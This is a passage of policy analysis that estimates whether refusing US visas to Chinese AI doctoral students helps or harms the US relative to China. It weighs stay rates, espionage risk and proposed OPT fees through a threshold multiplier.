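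An estimate of r should compare Yang Zhilin with the researcher he would have become without his years in Pittsburgh, not with an average Chinese engineer. He already had a degree from Tsinghua and would probably have been an outstanding researcher if he had stayed in Beijing. A factor of eight seems too high for most people who return straight after a doctorate, since much of what they learned is in published papers. It is more plausible for someone who has led a long training run at a frontier laboratory.

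The calculation so far includes only China's gain. By refusing visas, the US also loses the 870 people who would have stayed. If the US values gaining one researcher as much as keeping one from China, admission is better unless r exceeds (870 + 800) / 100, or 16.7. If half returned and 470 stayed, the threshold would be about 2.5. Both thresholds would be lower if equally good students from other countries took some of the empty places.

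Espionage could also lower the threshold for helping China. In the earlier example of a laboratory's staff, 4 of 2,000 Chinese nationals would pass secrets to a foreign state. At that rate, about two of the 870 who stayed would do so. If each were worth as much to China as 200 home-trained researchers, the threshold would fall from 8 to 4.

The 87% stay rate is the weakest number in the example because it comes from established authors. New students have not yet built careers in the US and may have more trouble getting permission to work. The historical stay rate for Chinese doctoral students, about 90%, is closer to what a visa officer needs, but it also describes earlier generations.

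Policy can change the stay rate too. In the Institute for Progress's survey, foreign students said they would be 40–80% less likely to try to stay if the government imposed fees like those it has proposed for OPT. People often exaggerate such intentions. But if 40% of the 870 left and four-fifths of those went to China, the number in China would rise from 100 to about 378, and the threshold would fall from 8 to 2.1. If 80% left, the threshold would fall to 1.2. These graduates would know less than someone returning from a frontier laboratory, but US policy would still be sending US-trained people to a competitor.

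A visa refusal may also be hard to reverse. A student who stays in China and becomes a senior AI researcher may later need official permission to travel, so the US might not get a second chance to recruit them.
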